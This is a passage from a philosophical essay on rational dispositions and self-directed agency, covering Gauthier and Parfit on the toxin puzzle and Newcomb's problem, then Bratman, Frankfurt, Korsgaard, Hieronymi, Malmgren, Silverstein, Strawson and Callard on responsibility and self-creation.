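- (B) It is rational to act on a disposition if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better.
- (C) It is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that having it now is making one's life go better.

Version (A) implies that it is rational to refuse and die. Gauthier once accepted this, but he later moved to (B), which seems to avoid it because the threat-ignorer can now see that his disposition was a mistake. But if the same disposition saved his life some years ago, acquiring it still made his life go better on the whole, so (B) also implies that it is rational to die rather than give up a coconut. Parfit adds that a rescue party may have just landed, in which case the man could hand over the coconut and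 soon be free.

Version (C) gives a sensible answer about the coconut, but it no longer supports keeping promises. Once the farmer's crop is in, being trustworthy does him no good unless he is negotiating another agreement. He would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break his promise. (B) and (C) also differ on the toxin puzzle. If the woman somehow formed the intention and got the money, she should drink according to (B), because the million dollars she gained from the intention outweighs a day's illness. Under (C) she should not drink, because by the afternoon the intention no longer benefits her.

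Gauthier also argued that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. He was replying to David Lewis, who had claimed that it could be rational to intend to retaliate against a nuclear attack, though retaliation itself would be irrational. Parfit answered that a policy of deterrence requires only the intention to retaliate. If the action made the policy succeed, the action would not be bad for the agent. Someone can choose a disposition as a whole, knowing that it will lead to some bad actions, and need not think those actions are good.

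In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, Mele (1996) also criticises Gauthier's solution to the toxin puzzle and a related one by Edward McClennen. But Mintoff (1996) defends Gauthier's general approach, drawing on Michael Bratman's theory of intention to argue that it can be rational to act on an intention that it was rational to form.

### The stranded driver

Gauthier's view is more attractive when the disposition is ordinary. In another of Parfit's examples, a man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and promises her a large reward, payable when they reach his house. But he cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying her once he is home would be worse for him, so she can tell that he won't pay, and she leaves him there.

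He would be home if he were trustworthy, and deciding to keep his promise would help him. But he knows that he wouldn't keep it, and he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. He is in the same position as the woman with the toxin, except that he is not forbidden to use hypnosis.

Parfit applies the self-interest theory, on which it is irrational for anyone to do what he believes will be worse for himself. The theory implies that the man should become trustworthy if he can, but that it would then be irrational for him to pay the reward. That sounds odd, because paying a debt is nothing like burning one's own manuscripts. Parfit allows that it may be rational to keep a promise even when doing so is worse for oneself, but he argues that the benefits of being trustworthy don't show this. If the man ought to pay, a better explanation is that the other driver took him home because he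 promised to pay her.

Even if people would be better off believing Gauthier's theory, that would not make it true. Gauthier originally started from the self-interest theory, argued that by its standard people should adopt his own theory instead, and concluded that his own theory was true. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with the reply that if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two contradict each other, and if the self-interest theory is false, its recommendations are no evidence for anything. A belief can also be useful but false, as it would be if a demon rewarded people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie.

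Parfit's view has its own uncomfortable consequence, that sensible people may often do things they consider irrational. Kate is a writer who wants above all to write good books. She works so hard that she collapses from exhaustion and becomes depressed. She believes this overwork is irrational, because she thinks only happiness matters for her own good. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her, and she would be less happy overall. She can therefore say, strangely but accurately, that she is not irrational even though her overwork is, since it would be irrational to get rid of the desire that causes it.

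### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969, makes it possible to calculate what a disposition is worth. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a predictor that is right 99% of the time puts the million in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves the box empty otherwise.

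Suppose the agent hears about the game a week in advance and can change its own dispositions before the predictor examines it. The expected values are:

- Disposed to take one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Disposed to take both: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the action that would cause the best results. A week before the game, becoming a one-boxer would affect what the predictor finds and therefore what it puts in the box, so the theory implies that the agent should make the change, even if it costs up to $979,000. With these prizes, the one-box disposition is worth more than the two-box disposition whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

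After the prediction, the agent cannot change what is in the opaque box. Let *q* be the probability that it contains the million. Taking that box alone is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. An agent that first learned of the game after the prediction would therefore lose $1,000 by becoming a one-boxer. By the same reasoning, an agent that became a one-boxer a week ago would do better to change back.

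Goldstein (2003), in *Examining boxing and toxin*, describes the torment of a player in this position, who wants to have a one-boxer's temperament when the predictor examines her and then for it to change, without her planning it, when she chooses. The change has to be unplanned because a good predictor would probably detect a plan to change back, just as the billionaire's scanner would detect a plan not to drink.

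A defender of causal decision theory can answer this objection with Parfit's reply on behalf of the self-interest theory. Under causal decision theory, the agent should change its disposition while changing would help, so the theory is not at fault if an agent fails to do this and ends up with $1,000. The reply is weaker when the agent first hears about the game after the prediction. The defender then has to say that the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose irrationally, much as Gauthier's demon rewards people for false beliefs.

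Under evidential decision theory, a rival view, agents should choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Taking only the opaque box is good evidence that it contains the million, so the theory recommends taking one box even after the prediction, and an agent that follows it does not have to change itself to do so.

A causal decision theorist can prepare in several ways. The predictor forecasts the agent's action, so anything that reliably makes the agent take one box will work. For example, the agent could give a friend $2,000 and tell him to return it only if the agent takes one box. Taking both boxes would then gain $1,000 and lose $2,000. This precommitment doesn't change the agent's disposition to take the more profitable option. An agent that could alter its own workings might instead change its decision rule, or its utility function (the rule by which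 it ranks outcomes) so that the extra $1,000 no longer mattered to it.

### Is the later self bound or overruled?

Whether a person is still in control when they carry out an earlier decision depends on how that decision produces the action.

*A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) distinguishes managing oneself from governing oneself. People govern themselves when their own practical standpoint, roughly what they care about and plan to do, guides their actions. To govern oneself over a period, one has to do so at each relevant time within it. Ulysses managed himself successfully, but while the Sirens sang, the rope kept him from acting on his own standpoint. Bratman also thinks a rational planner has to suppose that carrying out the plan will be rationally permissible when the time comes. If Kavka is right that the woman will have no reason to drink, a plan to drink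 the toxin fails this test.

Resisting temptation is a harder case. Suppose a woman resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party. She knows that once she is there she will think it better to drink more, and that she would regret doing so the next day. She seems to act against her own judgment at the time if she keeps her resolution, and she abandons her plan if she gives in. Neither looks like self-governance, although people usually think of willpower as a clear example of it.

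Bratman's solution is that she may also care about governing her own life over time. If she cares enough, that concern can shift her standpoint at the party back in favor of her resolution. She would then think it better to stop at one drink, so keeping the resolution wouldn't go against her present judgment.

The same concern might seem to support drinking the toxin, since that would also carry out an earlier decision. Bratman separates the two cases by whether the person will later regret what she did. The woman at the party won't regret having kept her resolution, but someone who drank the toxin after getting the money would regret drinking it. Bratman thinks plans usually extend far enough to include these later reactions.

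This seems right about both examples, but whether people later regret what they did depends on what they value. A man who cared about keeping his word would be glad to have paid the driver who took him home. Parfit's stranded driver would regret paying, so Bratman's account doesn't give him a way to make a promise he would keep.

Some philosophers think that even ordinary decisions threaten the later self's autonomy, a worry that Nefsky and Tenenbaum reject in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*. Suppose a woman decides at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch, and at noon she buys one without thinking about it again. Her morning self seems to have made her noon self its slave. Nefsky and Tenenbaum think this worry depends on treating the woman in the morning and the woman at noon as two different agents. The same woman made the decision and is carrying it out, so she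 is acting autonomously in the most ordinary sense.

David Velleman and Sarah Paul try to solve the problem by arguing that a decision gives the later self a new reason to carry it out. Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that the woman would then be eating the burrito partly to protect her autonomy, or her ability to make effective decisions, even though she chose it because it would be delicious. Giving someone a reason can also be a way to coerce them, as when a robber who says "your money or your life" gives his victim an excellent reason to hand over her wallet.

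Nefsky and Tenenbaum also disagree with Bratman about changes of mind between equally good options. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Bratman thinks that if the young man chose his mother and then switched, without coming to think that joining the Free French was better, he would govern himself less fully over time. Nefsky and Tenenbaum compare him to a shopper who keeps switching between a red shirt and a blue one that she likes equally. She is indecisive, but the same point of view guides her throughout. The comparison is persuasive, since that point of view never favoured one shirt over the other. If they are right, an earlier decision can guide someone, yet she can change her mind without failing to govern herself.

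Nefsky and Tenenbaum accept that people can manipulate their later selves. Someone might give away all her ice cream so that getting any would mean a trip across town, or hypnotise herself to walk to her office whenever she hears a certain theme song. The woman without ice cream has fruit for dessert because of a new intention, formed in circumstances she rigged, rather than because of her earlier decision to have fruit. They also say that someone who has changed her mind and still acts on her old view is not acting autonomously.

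These concessions matter more than personal identity in the disputed cases. The man who burns his manuscripts is the same person who took the drug, but that doesn't make burning them an autonomous act. The one-boxer's case depends on how her disposition works. If she still wanted the extra $1,000 and thought she should take it, but a hypnotic command stopped her, her earlier self would have overruled her. If she had lost interest in the $1,000, she would be doing what she wanted, although she might have manipulated herself into wanting it.

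### What a decision can do by itself

A decision is usually enough when the agent expects to have some reason to carry it out and no stronger reason not to. This is why people can decide in the morning what to have for lunch, or choose between two equally good shirts. If-then plans, like the one about the kettle, also need only a decision. People who care about keeping their resolutions can settle more by decision than people who don't, because having made a resolution gives them a further reason to carry it out later.

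Deciding now to act later is not enough when the agent can foresee that it will have no good reason to act and a clear reason not to. The stranded driver, the woman with the toxin and the causal decision theorist who wants to become a one-boxer are all in this position. They need a mechanism that changes either the consequences of their choice or how they will respond. A penalty for breaking a promise changes the consequences and leaves the person's disposition alone. Practice, hypnosis, drugs and rewriting a decision rule can change the disposition itself.

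The woman with the toxin might not need a mechanism if she believed Gauthier's theory in version (B), because she would then think it rational to drink after getting the money and could intend to do so. But Parfit points out that she may then face a similar problem, because she would have to acquire this belief for its benefits. Someone who already accepted the theory could win the million by making a decision, though someone who thought it false would probably need a hypnotist to change her mind, which the billionaire's contract does not allow.

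## Whether self-directed action can explain agency

A woman who wants whisky every night can also want to stop wanting it, and she can act to change that desire. Infants and most animals probably can't do this. Some philosophers have concluded that this ability is what makes adult humans agents in the full sense, or what makes them responsible for what they do. Harry Frankfurt and Christine Korsgaard developed the best-known accounts of this kind. The obvious worry is that acting to change one's desires is already an exercise of agency, so the ability to do so may presuppose what it is meant to explain.

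### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something, such as a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. He defined a person's will as the desire that actually moves her to act. A person who wants a particular desire to be her will has what he called a second-order volition.

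Frankfurt illustrated the theory with three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain. He wants to act on his desire to abstain, but he always takes the drug. The willing addict is happy with his craving and, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever was necessary to get it back if it began to fade. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him. He may be good at working out how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be someone who wants it.

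Frankfurt used these cases to explain what a person is and what it is to have free will. The willing and unwilling addicts are persons because they form second-order volitions, and the wanton is not. In a teaching handout, Sider turns Frankfurt's idea of free will into a test. Someone's will is free if she has the will she wants and would have had a different will had she wanted a different one. The unwilling addict fails because he doesn't want the will he has. The willing addict has the will he wants but also fails, because his addiction would have moved him even if he had wanted a different will.

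None of this explains what makes something an agent, since the wanton takes the drug on purpose. Frankfurt also denied that people need free will to be morally responsible, and he thought the willing addict might be responsible for taking the drug. But he and others later used the hierarchy of desires to explain what makes a desire or choice really a person's own.

*Segmented Agency* (Millgram 2013) describes the regress that follows. Suppose the desire to abstain is really the unwilling addict's own because he wants it to move him. He might still regard that second-order desire as something his parents drilled into him. If it needs a third-order desire to back it, the third will need a fourth. If he stops the series by deciding which desire is his, the theory has added an extra agent who chooses between the desires. Frankfurt's 1971 answer was that someone who commits himself decisively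 to a first-order desire settles the matter for all higher orders at once, but committing oneself sounds like something an agent does.

Bratman tries to describe this structure without presupposing an agent behind it. Millgram explains that Bratman replaces higher-order desires with standing plans about which desires to treat as reasons. The drinker might plan never to treat her craving as a reason to drink. Such a plan represents her own standpoint because it helps to keep her life coherent over the years. She must also be satisfied with the plan, which means only that it doesn't conflict with her other plans of this kind. Being satisfied therefore requires no further desire or decision, so the regress stops.

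Millgram doubts that such plans are always a person's own. Some universities have honour codes that require professors to treat every student's work as honest. A professor may follow the code in everything he says and does and still be sure that a student cheated.

### Korsgaard on self-constitution

On the standard theory of action, mental states cause a person's movements. Critics object that this leaves out the agent, who becomes only the place where the causing happens. Korsgaard's account responds to this objection. *Korsgaard's Constitutivism Reframed* (Berdini, 2017) quotes her as saying that she is "not the mere location of a causally effective desire" but the agent who acts on it. For Korsgaard, an action has to come from the person as a whole, not from some force at work in them. People achieve this by deliberating and choosing in a way that unifies them, and they thereby constitute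 themselves as agents.

Suppose the drinker reaches for the bottle just because her craving is her strongest impulse. Korsgaard would say that the craving moved her, and that she would be the one acting if she asked whether the craving gave her a reason to drink and followed a principle she was prepared to stand by.

Korsgaard's main aim is to explain why anyone has to follow the principles of practical reason, which she thinks include the basic principles of morality. According to Garnett's review of her book *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard thinks these principles are part of what agency is, so anyone who tries to act is already trying to follow them. Similarly, anyone who tries to play chess is already trying to move the bishop diagonally.

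Korsgaard saw that self-constitution sounds impossible, because a person would have to exist already in order to constitute herself, and if she already existed, she wouldn't need to. She answers that constituting oneself is an activity that continues for as long as the agent does, not a first event that brings the agent into being. A giraffe, for example, stays alive by eating, breathing and replacing its worn-out tissue, so being a giraffe is largely a matter of continually making oneself into one. Nobody thinks the giraffe had to exist beforehand to start this process. Korsgaard thinks being a person is likewise something one does all the time.

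This answer removes the puzzle about the first moment, but the comparison does less to explain agency. Much of a giraffe's self-maintenance takes place in its cells and organs, and a biologist can describe it without assuming that the giraffe does anything on purpose. Korsgaard, however, is talking about deliberating and choosing, which already require an agent. Her answer therefore shows how an agent could remain one by acting, but not how something else could become an agent by acting. Korsgaard could accept this, because her argument about practical principles depends on what agency consists in and doesn't require her to derive agency from anything more basic.

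People who act without much unity are also a problem for her account. Berdini argues that people with what she calls disorders of agency are still genuine agents, and that Korsgaard's norms are neither necessary nor sufficient to account for them. The unwilling addict may be an example. He is badly divided, but if he waits until his family is asleep and hides the needle afterwards, it is hard to deny that he is acting.

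### Hieronymi's circularity objection

Hieronymi (2013), in *Reflection and Responsibility*, criticises the whole strategy of explaining responsibility by people's capacity to reflect on themselves. She thinks it appeals to philosophers because the alternatives are unattractive. Immanuel Kant and Roderick Chisholm treated people as the ultimate source of their actions, in a mysterious way that facts about their psychology could not fully explain. R. E. Hobart argued in 1934 that people are responsible for whatever reveals their character, even if they never had control over it. Hieronymi objects that this leaves out the person's activity. Reflection seems to offer a middle way, because people who did not create themselves can still examine and change what they are like.

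Her objection can be set out in steps:

1. On the reflective account, people are responsible for their intentional actions because they can reflect on themselves and so control themselves.
2. Reflecting on something gives a person control over it only if she can also change it to match her idea of how it should be.
3. Changing oneself in this way is an intentional action whose object is oneself.
4. If we don't know why people are responsible for their intentional actions, pointing to another intentional action cannot tell us.

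Therefore the capacity to control oneself through reflection cannot explain why people are responsible for their intentional actions.

For the second step, Hieronymi borrows Kant's example of a creature that could contemplate its own happy condition while instinct controlled everything it did. To have control as well as reflection, the creature would also need the kind of power that people have over furniture. Someone who wants to rearrange a room pictures where the sofa should go and then moves it. Similarly, someone who wants to change a craving might practise refusing whisky for three months. This is managerial control, and practising is an intentional action, which is the point of the third step.

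Hieronymi supports the last step by considering what people are responsible for besides their actions. A woman is responsible for her dog's bad behaviour because the dog is hers and she can train it or keep it on a lead. Hieronymi calls this jurisdiction. It explains her responsibility for the dog by her responsibility for what she does about it. Her responsibility for her actions cannot be explained in the same way, because each action would need a further action that could have controlled it, and the explanation would never end.

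Steven Gross suggested to Hieronymi that a person might be able to influence each of their actions through another action. Hieronymi replies that even if this were true of every action, it would not explain why people are responsible for any of them.

A defender of reflection could deny the third step by saying that reflecting on oneself is a special kind of activity and not an intentional action. Bratman's standing plans might play this role, because they shape a person's choices without her having to step in. Hieronymi allows that there may be such an activity, but she asks what it is and why it would make anyone responsible. If a person's mind simply changes when she thinks critically about her attitudes, it isn't clear why this makes her more responsible than forming those attitudes did.

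### Settling a question

Hieronymi's alternative starts from an observation by Elizabeth Anscombe. When someone does something intentionally, others can ask her why, meaning what her reasons were. "For no particular reason" is an answer, just as "none" is an answer when someone asks how much money is in her pocket. If she says she didn't know she was doing it, she rejects the question instead of answering it. Hieronymi suggests that people who ask why assume she has settled for herself the question of whether to do it.

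She thinks this also explains responsibility. On her account, being responsible for something means being open to judgments because of it, such as that one was petty or generous, and to reactions such as resentment or gratitude. Someone who ends a fight has settled the question of whether to end it, and her answer shows something about what she thinks is worth doing. Depending on her reasons, others may think she was mature or that she betrayed her friends. They are judging the mind her answer revealed, so they don't need to know whether she also controlled her mind by acting on it.

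Settling a question isn't voluntary in the way action is, as the toxin puzzle showed for intentions. In Hieronymi's more ordinary example, a man who doesn't want to get married would gladly intend to marry, because the intention would please his partner, if he could then skip the wedding. But he can't form the intention without settling the question of whether to marry.

According to Hieronymi, responsibility depends on this limit. If he could adopt a view of marriage to please his partner, having that view would show only that he wanted to please his partner, not what he thought of marriage. She concludes that people cannot have voluntary control over the things for which they are most fundamentally responsible.

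Her own view could seem circular too, since settling a question is something agents do. She accepts that people are active when they decide, but she doesn't count deciding as an intentional action, so she isn't explaining intentional actions by appeal to another one. This avoids the circle, but it doesn't explain how a creature comes to be able to settle questions. When people ask her why deciding counts as activity, given that decisions result from things that are not the person's own activity, she says only that she can't make sense of someone who forms intentions passively and becomes active in carrying them out. She explains responsibility for action by appeal to a more basic kind of agency, which she takes for granted.

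### Does responsibility require the capacity to change oneself?

A more cautious defender of reflection could accept that people are responsible because they settle questions, but add that this is only true of creatures who can also reflect on their answers and change them. This would give up the first step of the argument, because the capacity for self-control would be a condition of responsibility rather than its explanation. Hieronymi asks why responsibility should require that capacity.

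She agrees that people can, and often should, manage their own minds. Suppose a woman sits on a prize committee that isn't supposed to know who the candidates are. Her colleagues begin to gossip, and instead of leaving the room she stays and learns that the fourth candidate is Jones. People can ask her what evidence she has for this belief, as they can with any belief. They can also blame her for negligence in acquiring it, much as they could if she let her dog run loose. That blame makes sense only because she could have managed what she came to believe.

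Hieronymi also values what she calls authenticity, which people gain by questioning the assumptions that shaped them. She regards it as an important kind of freedom and roughly the aim of a liberal education, though people without it are still responsible for what they do.

Hieronymi's objection is therefore consistent with people being able to change themselves. The drinker can still get rid of her craving by practising, and her friends may reasonably expect her to try. Hieronymi denies only that this ability explains why the drinker is responsible for drinking.

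People who make the capacity a condition of responsibility often argue that it would be unfair to resent someone for faults they could never have avoided. Hieronymi replies that resentment is a reaction, not a penalty that anyone decides to impose. She compares it to distrust. An unreliable woman may never have had a chance to become reliable. That may be tragic, but it isn't unfair of her friends to distrust her, because she is unreliable.

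The comparison is persuasive for attitudes. But people who resent someone usually treat him worse too, and that treatment can be unfair. Hieronymi distinguishes resenting people from deliberately making them feel bad, although she admits that the two often go together. A defender of reflection could make the narrower claim that only people who could have done better deserve to be deliberately made to feel bad.

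Another argument is that moral demands apply only to people who can meet them. But Hieronymi thinks moral demands are more like those of a hymn than those of an opera. A composer can write an opera for particular singers, but a hymn has to suit a typical congregation, and nobody will rewrite it for the members who sing it badly.

Hieronymi still has to explain why the creatures people hold responsible all seem able to reflect on themselves. A cat that ignores its owner's wishes is annoying, but resenting the cat would be odd. She tentatively suggests that showing disrespect requires the ability to recognise what other people are entitled to expect. Recognising this requires thinking about other minds, and a creature that can do that can presumably think about its own. The ability to reflect would then accompany responsibility without providing the control that explains it.

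### Malmgren on why reflection matters

Malmgren (2019), in *On fundamental responsibility*, agrees that no self-directed action can explain the most basic kind of responsibility, but she thinks this responsibility requires reflection for another reason. She focuses mainly on beliefs and intentions, which, unlike headaches, can be rational or irrational. In her view, people are responsible for these states because they have a certain kind of control over them and can know about them. She explains the control without mentioning reflection.

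Malmgren calls this control direct deliberative leverage and notes that it is close to Hieronymi's evaluative control. People have it over a kind of mental state if deliberation normally produces states of that kind with no further action or attitude in between, as it does with beliefs but not with headaches. She thinks the difference lies in how minds are built, since part of what makes something a belief or an intention is that deliberation can produce it.

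Deliberation can be very simple. A small child at the top of the stairs imagines going down and falling. She comes to believe that she would fall, she doesn't want to, and she forms an intention to stay. Malmgren counts this as deliberation, provided the child's intention is suitably sensitive to what she believes and wants. The child doesn't have to think about her own mind, or even think of the danger as a reason for staying.

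But Malmgren doesn't think small children are responsible for their attitudes in the way adults are, because they can't yet tell what they believe and why. She explains why this matters with examples about ladybirds. Someone who steps on a ladybird he had no reason to think was there has an excuse, and a blind man always has one. If nobody could detect ladybirds at all, a rule against stepping on them wouldn't apply to anyone. The rule still wouldn't apply if people had a reflex that made their feet twitch whenever a ladybird was underneath, so that it could escape.

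Malmgren concludes that a rule applies to people only if they can tell, at least some of the time, whether they are breaking it. Many rules about belief and intention concern people's reasons for believing or intending something. For instance, nobody should believe something just because it would be nice if it were true. Such rules can apply only to people who have some idea of what their reasons are.

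This is a good answer to Hieronymi, who doubted that anyone could say why responsibility requires reflection without appealing to control. Malmgren rejects the first step's assumption that reflection matters because it gives people control. But suppose a small child, too young to know what her reasons are, has just watched her brother eat the last biscuit and still believes there is another in the tin because she wants one. Her belief looks like a clear case of wishful thinking, yet on Malmgren's view it cannot be irrational.

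Malmgren also relies on her examples to show that people have to be able to detect when they are breaking a rule, and she postpones the question of why. Hieronymi could reply that some faults don't depend on the person knowing about them. Hieronymi describes a man whose self-esteem depends on being male, and whose chauvinism nobody has ever questioned. He may have little idea why he dismisses what women say, but the women he dismisses can still resent it. The two philosophers may be explaining different things, since Malmgren mainly asks when attitudes can be irrational, while Hieronymi mainly asks when people can reasonably resent them.

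Malmgren's account doesn't support explaining agency in terms of reflection, because the child on the stairs deliberates and acts for a reason before she can reflect on herself.

### Acting for a reason and judging it to be one

Many philosophers connect human agency with the capacity to recognise reasons and respond to them as reasons. Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, calls this normative self-governance. If people had to inspect and approve each motive before acting, normative self-governance would come close to acting on oneself. Silverstein thinks that people can act for reasons without first judging them to be good ones, and he considers two ways to account for this.

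Kieran Setiya separates agency from normative self-governance. He imagines a man who runs out of a burning house and leaves his family inside. Asked why he is running, the man says that the house is on fire. He admits that the fire doesn't justify running away and was a reason to go upstairs and rescue his family. The fire was still his reason for running. Setiya concludes that acting for a reason requires only a grasp of what explains one's action, and that guiding oneself by what would justify it is a separate capacity.

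A defender of self-directed action could use this separation to argue that acting on oneself explains self-governance, not agency. But that would concede the circularity objection's conclusion that acting on oneself does not explain agency.

Silverstein rejects the separation of agency from self-governance because it leaves too much unexplained. As far as he can see, it makes sense to criticise any creature that acts for reasons when it acts for bad ones. If the two capacities are distinct, something has to explain why they always occur together. Setiya can explain why self-governance requires agency, because people can't stop themselves from acting on bad reasons if they don't know what their reasons are, but he can't explain why every agent should be capable of self-governance. Silverstein admits that he can't prove that an agent without this capacity is impossible, but he finds one hard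 to imagine.

Malmgren's child stays at the top of the stairs for a reason, but she may be too young to criticise for acting on bad reasons. Silverstein could say that she isn't yet a full agent. But if full agency simply means being open to this kind of criticism, the connection between the two is true by definition.

David Velleman's approach, which Silverstein prefers, does not separate agency from self-governance. Velleman argues that people can respond to what makes something a good reason without thinking of it in those terms. Similarly, someone can think about Superman while thinking of him only as Clark Kent, because they are the same person. In Velleman's view, an agent can respond to a reason's justifying force by seeing how the reason would make sense of her action.

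Silverstein points out that this works only if the property of making sense of an action is the same as the property of justifying it. Velleman's approach therefore needs a reductive account of reasons, one that identifies being a reason with some property that can be described without words like "justify" or "ought". Velleman has disowned that project and many philosophers think it is hopeless, but Silverstein defends such an account.

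Silverstein doesn't discuss Hieronymi's argument, but his position could be used to deny its third step. If a person governs herself just by responding to the force of her reasons, she doesn't have to act on herself. Self-governance would then be much like settling a question. This would protect self-governance from the charge of circularity, but it relies on a disputed theory of reasons, and self-directed action would play no part in explaining agency.

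### Two levels of agency

Hieronymi's argument is about responsibility, but a similar argument about agency needs the premise that no exercise of agency can explain what makes something an agent. Someone who wants to explain agency by self-directed action can deny this premise on the ground that agency comes in more than one grade. If creatures with only minimal agency could act on themselves, those actions might explain how some of them became deliberative agents, who can weigh reasons. The explanation would not be circular, because it would use a simpler grade of agency to explain a more complex one.

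Korsgaard's work on animals supports part of this picture. Kohler (2021) explains that for Korsgaard a bird of prey sees a rodent as something to chase, because instinct has built the response into its perception. The bird can follow a standard without knowing about any. Kohler takes this to show that there are at least two degrees of self-determination. But creatures could differ in this way even if none ever moved from the lower degree to the higher by acting on itself.

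Suppose a small girl is alone with a birthday cake and has been told not to touch it. She expects to grab some, so she sits on her hands. She is acting intentionally on herself, though she hasn't weighed any reasons. With practice, she gets better at waiting, and while she waits, she begins to compare having cake now with making her mother angry later. She is now weighing reasons, and sitting on her hands partly explains how she became able to do so.

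The example shows that the premise is false if it covers every kind of explanation. But the girl has more than minimal agency when she sits on her hands. A bacterium steering toward food has minimal agency, and it can't anticipate its own misbehavior and take precautions against it. Self-directed action is intentional, so it requires something like beliefs and desires, including a belief about what one is likely to do. The reply therefore needs an intermediate grade of agency, which something other than self-directed action has to explain.

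Self-modification might explain agency, since a system can change its own later dispositions without meaning to. An infant who keeps reaching for things gets better at reaching, which changes what she will try to do next. Minimal agency is enough for this, but the infant isn't intentionally acting on herself, so the explanation would not rely on self-directed action.

The explanation is also only causal. Another girl might learn to weigh reasons from her parents, or simply as her brain matured, without ever sitting on her hands. She would be just as much a deliberative agent as the first girl. So acting on oneself can be one way of becoming a deliberative agent, but deliberative agency can't consist in it.

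The reply works less well for responsibility. Hieronymi says it isn't clear why shaping herself should make a person responsible if she wasn't already responsible for the actions that shaped her. A small girl who sits on her hands is hardly responsible for the kind of adult this will help make her. When she grows up, she can still be responsible for what she does, but on Hieronymi's view that is because of the questions she settles as an adult. Someone who insists that she must also be responsible for having become that adult will need an earlier responsible choice to explain it, and then one before that. Galen Strawson uses this regress to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

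## The regress of self-creation

The woman who practised refusing whisky for three months changed herself. She started because she cared about her health and kept going because she is stubborn. Strawson (1994) argues in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that however far back she traces her character, she will never find a choice that makes her ultimately responsible for it.

### The Basic Argument

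Strawson gives several versions of what he calls the Basic Argument. The fullest runs roughly as follows:

1. When a person acts for a reason, what she does depends on what she is like mentally.
2. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for what she is like, at least in some mental respects.
3. To be truly responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making herself so.
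4. She could make such a choice only if she already had some principles of choice, such as preferences, values or ideals. Call these P1.
5. Her choice makes her truly responsible for what she is like only if she is truly responsible for having P1.
6. So she must have chosen P1 as well, and to do that she needed earlier principles, P2.
7. The same goes for P2, and so on without end. True responsibility would require her to complete an infinite series of choices.
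8. Nobody can do that, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

The regress starts at step 6, where P1 has to meet the condition that step 3 set for her present character. That condition requires more than causing a trait. The woman whose nightly glass became a habit would not meet it, because she caused the habit but never chose to have it.

Strawson uses the story of heaven and hell to explain true responsibility. If people have such responsibility, then it at least makes sense to suppose that eternal torment could be a just punishment for some of them. Atheists can believe in it too. Strawson thinks the belief comes from ordinary moments of choice, as when someone on her way to buy a cake with her last ten pounds meets a charity collector on the steps of the shop. What she does next seems entirely up to her. But if the Basic Argument is sound, punishing people for their actions is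 ultimately no more just than punishing them for the colour of their hair.

The argument doesn't depend on determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If some of a person's traits came about by chance, she is no more responsible for them than for the traits she inherited.

Strawson also accepts that people can change, though he remarks that North Americans tend to exaggerate how far they can do so and that Europeans perhaps underestimate it. He argues that whether someone tries to reshape her character, how she goes about it and how well she succeeds all depend on what she is already like. Earlier efforts may have shaped some of that, but her first effort came from her genes, her upbringing or chance.

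The circularity objection is about what can explain agency or responsibility. Strawson assumes that people act for reasons and asks what they ultimately deserve. He and Hieronymi agree that nobody can control everything that leads to her choices, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions from this. Strawson holds that ultimate responsibility requires such control, so he concludes that nobody is ultimately responsible. Hieronymi concludes that responsibility must rest on something else.

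### Callard's dilemma

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) adapts Strawson's argument about moral responsibility into a puzzle about values. She uses "self-creation" to mean coming to value something new through one's own efforts, as when a woman who finds classical music dull learns to love it.

An agent's new value either follows from values she already has or it doesn't. If it does, she has only worked out what she was already committed to, and has created nothing. If it doesn't, it must have come to her by accident or from outside, so she did not make the change herself.

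Callard tests this on a person who comes to value something as a means to an end she already values. Suppose she values health and comes to value running because it is good for her health. If she had no feelings about running before, she has discovered a means to something she already wanted, and what she ultimately cares about hasn't changed. The change is more substantial if she used to hate running. But learning that running is good for her health doesn't explain that change, because she could have stopped caring about her health instead. Perhaps she cared about health more than she hated running, or had some other value that favored running. In either case, her old values determined the outcome. If nothing about her determined it, she took up running on a whim and is merely lucky that it suits her.

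Callard accepts that she may be very different by the end if working out what her values required took years and changed how she lives. It might therefore seem unfair to say that she has created nothing, but the same dilemma arises about how she came to value health in the first place. Her earlier selves are less and less able to create anything, and far enough back there is no self at all.

Sartre's young man, who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, faces the same problem. If he already cared deeply about his mother, his decision to stay with her did not create that value. If he cared little about her, his decision was arbitrary.

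### Endorsing and cultivating oneself

Frankfurt and Korsgaard both hold that people can approve or disapprove of their own motives. Callard argues that people cannot acquire new values this way, because they judge their motives by the values they already have. If a woman with three values asks whether the first is worth having, she will judge it from a point of view that already includes it. She could ask instead whether someone with only the other two should adopt it, but she is not that person, so she can't learn from the answer what she should value.

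She could also check whether her values fit together. She might realise that caring so much about her appearance conflicts with her deeper commitment to equality. But she would only learn what she ought to value, and she could still care about her appearance as much as ever.

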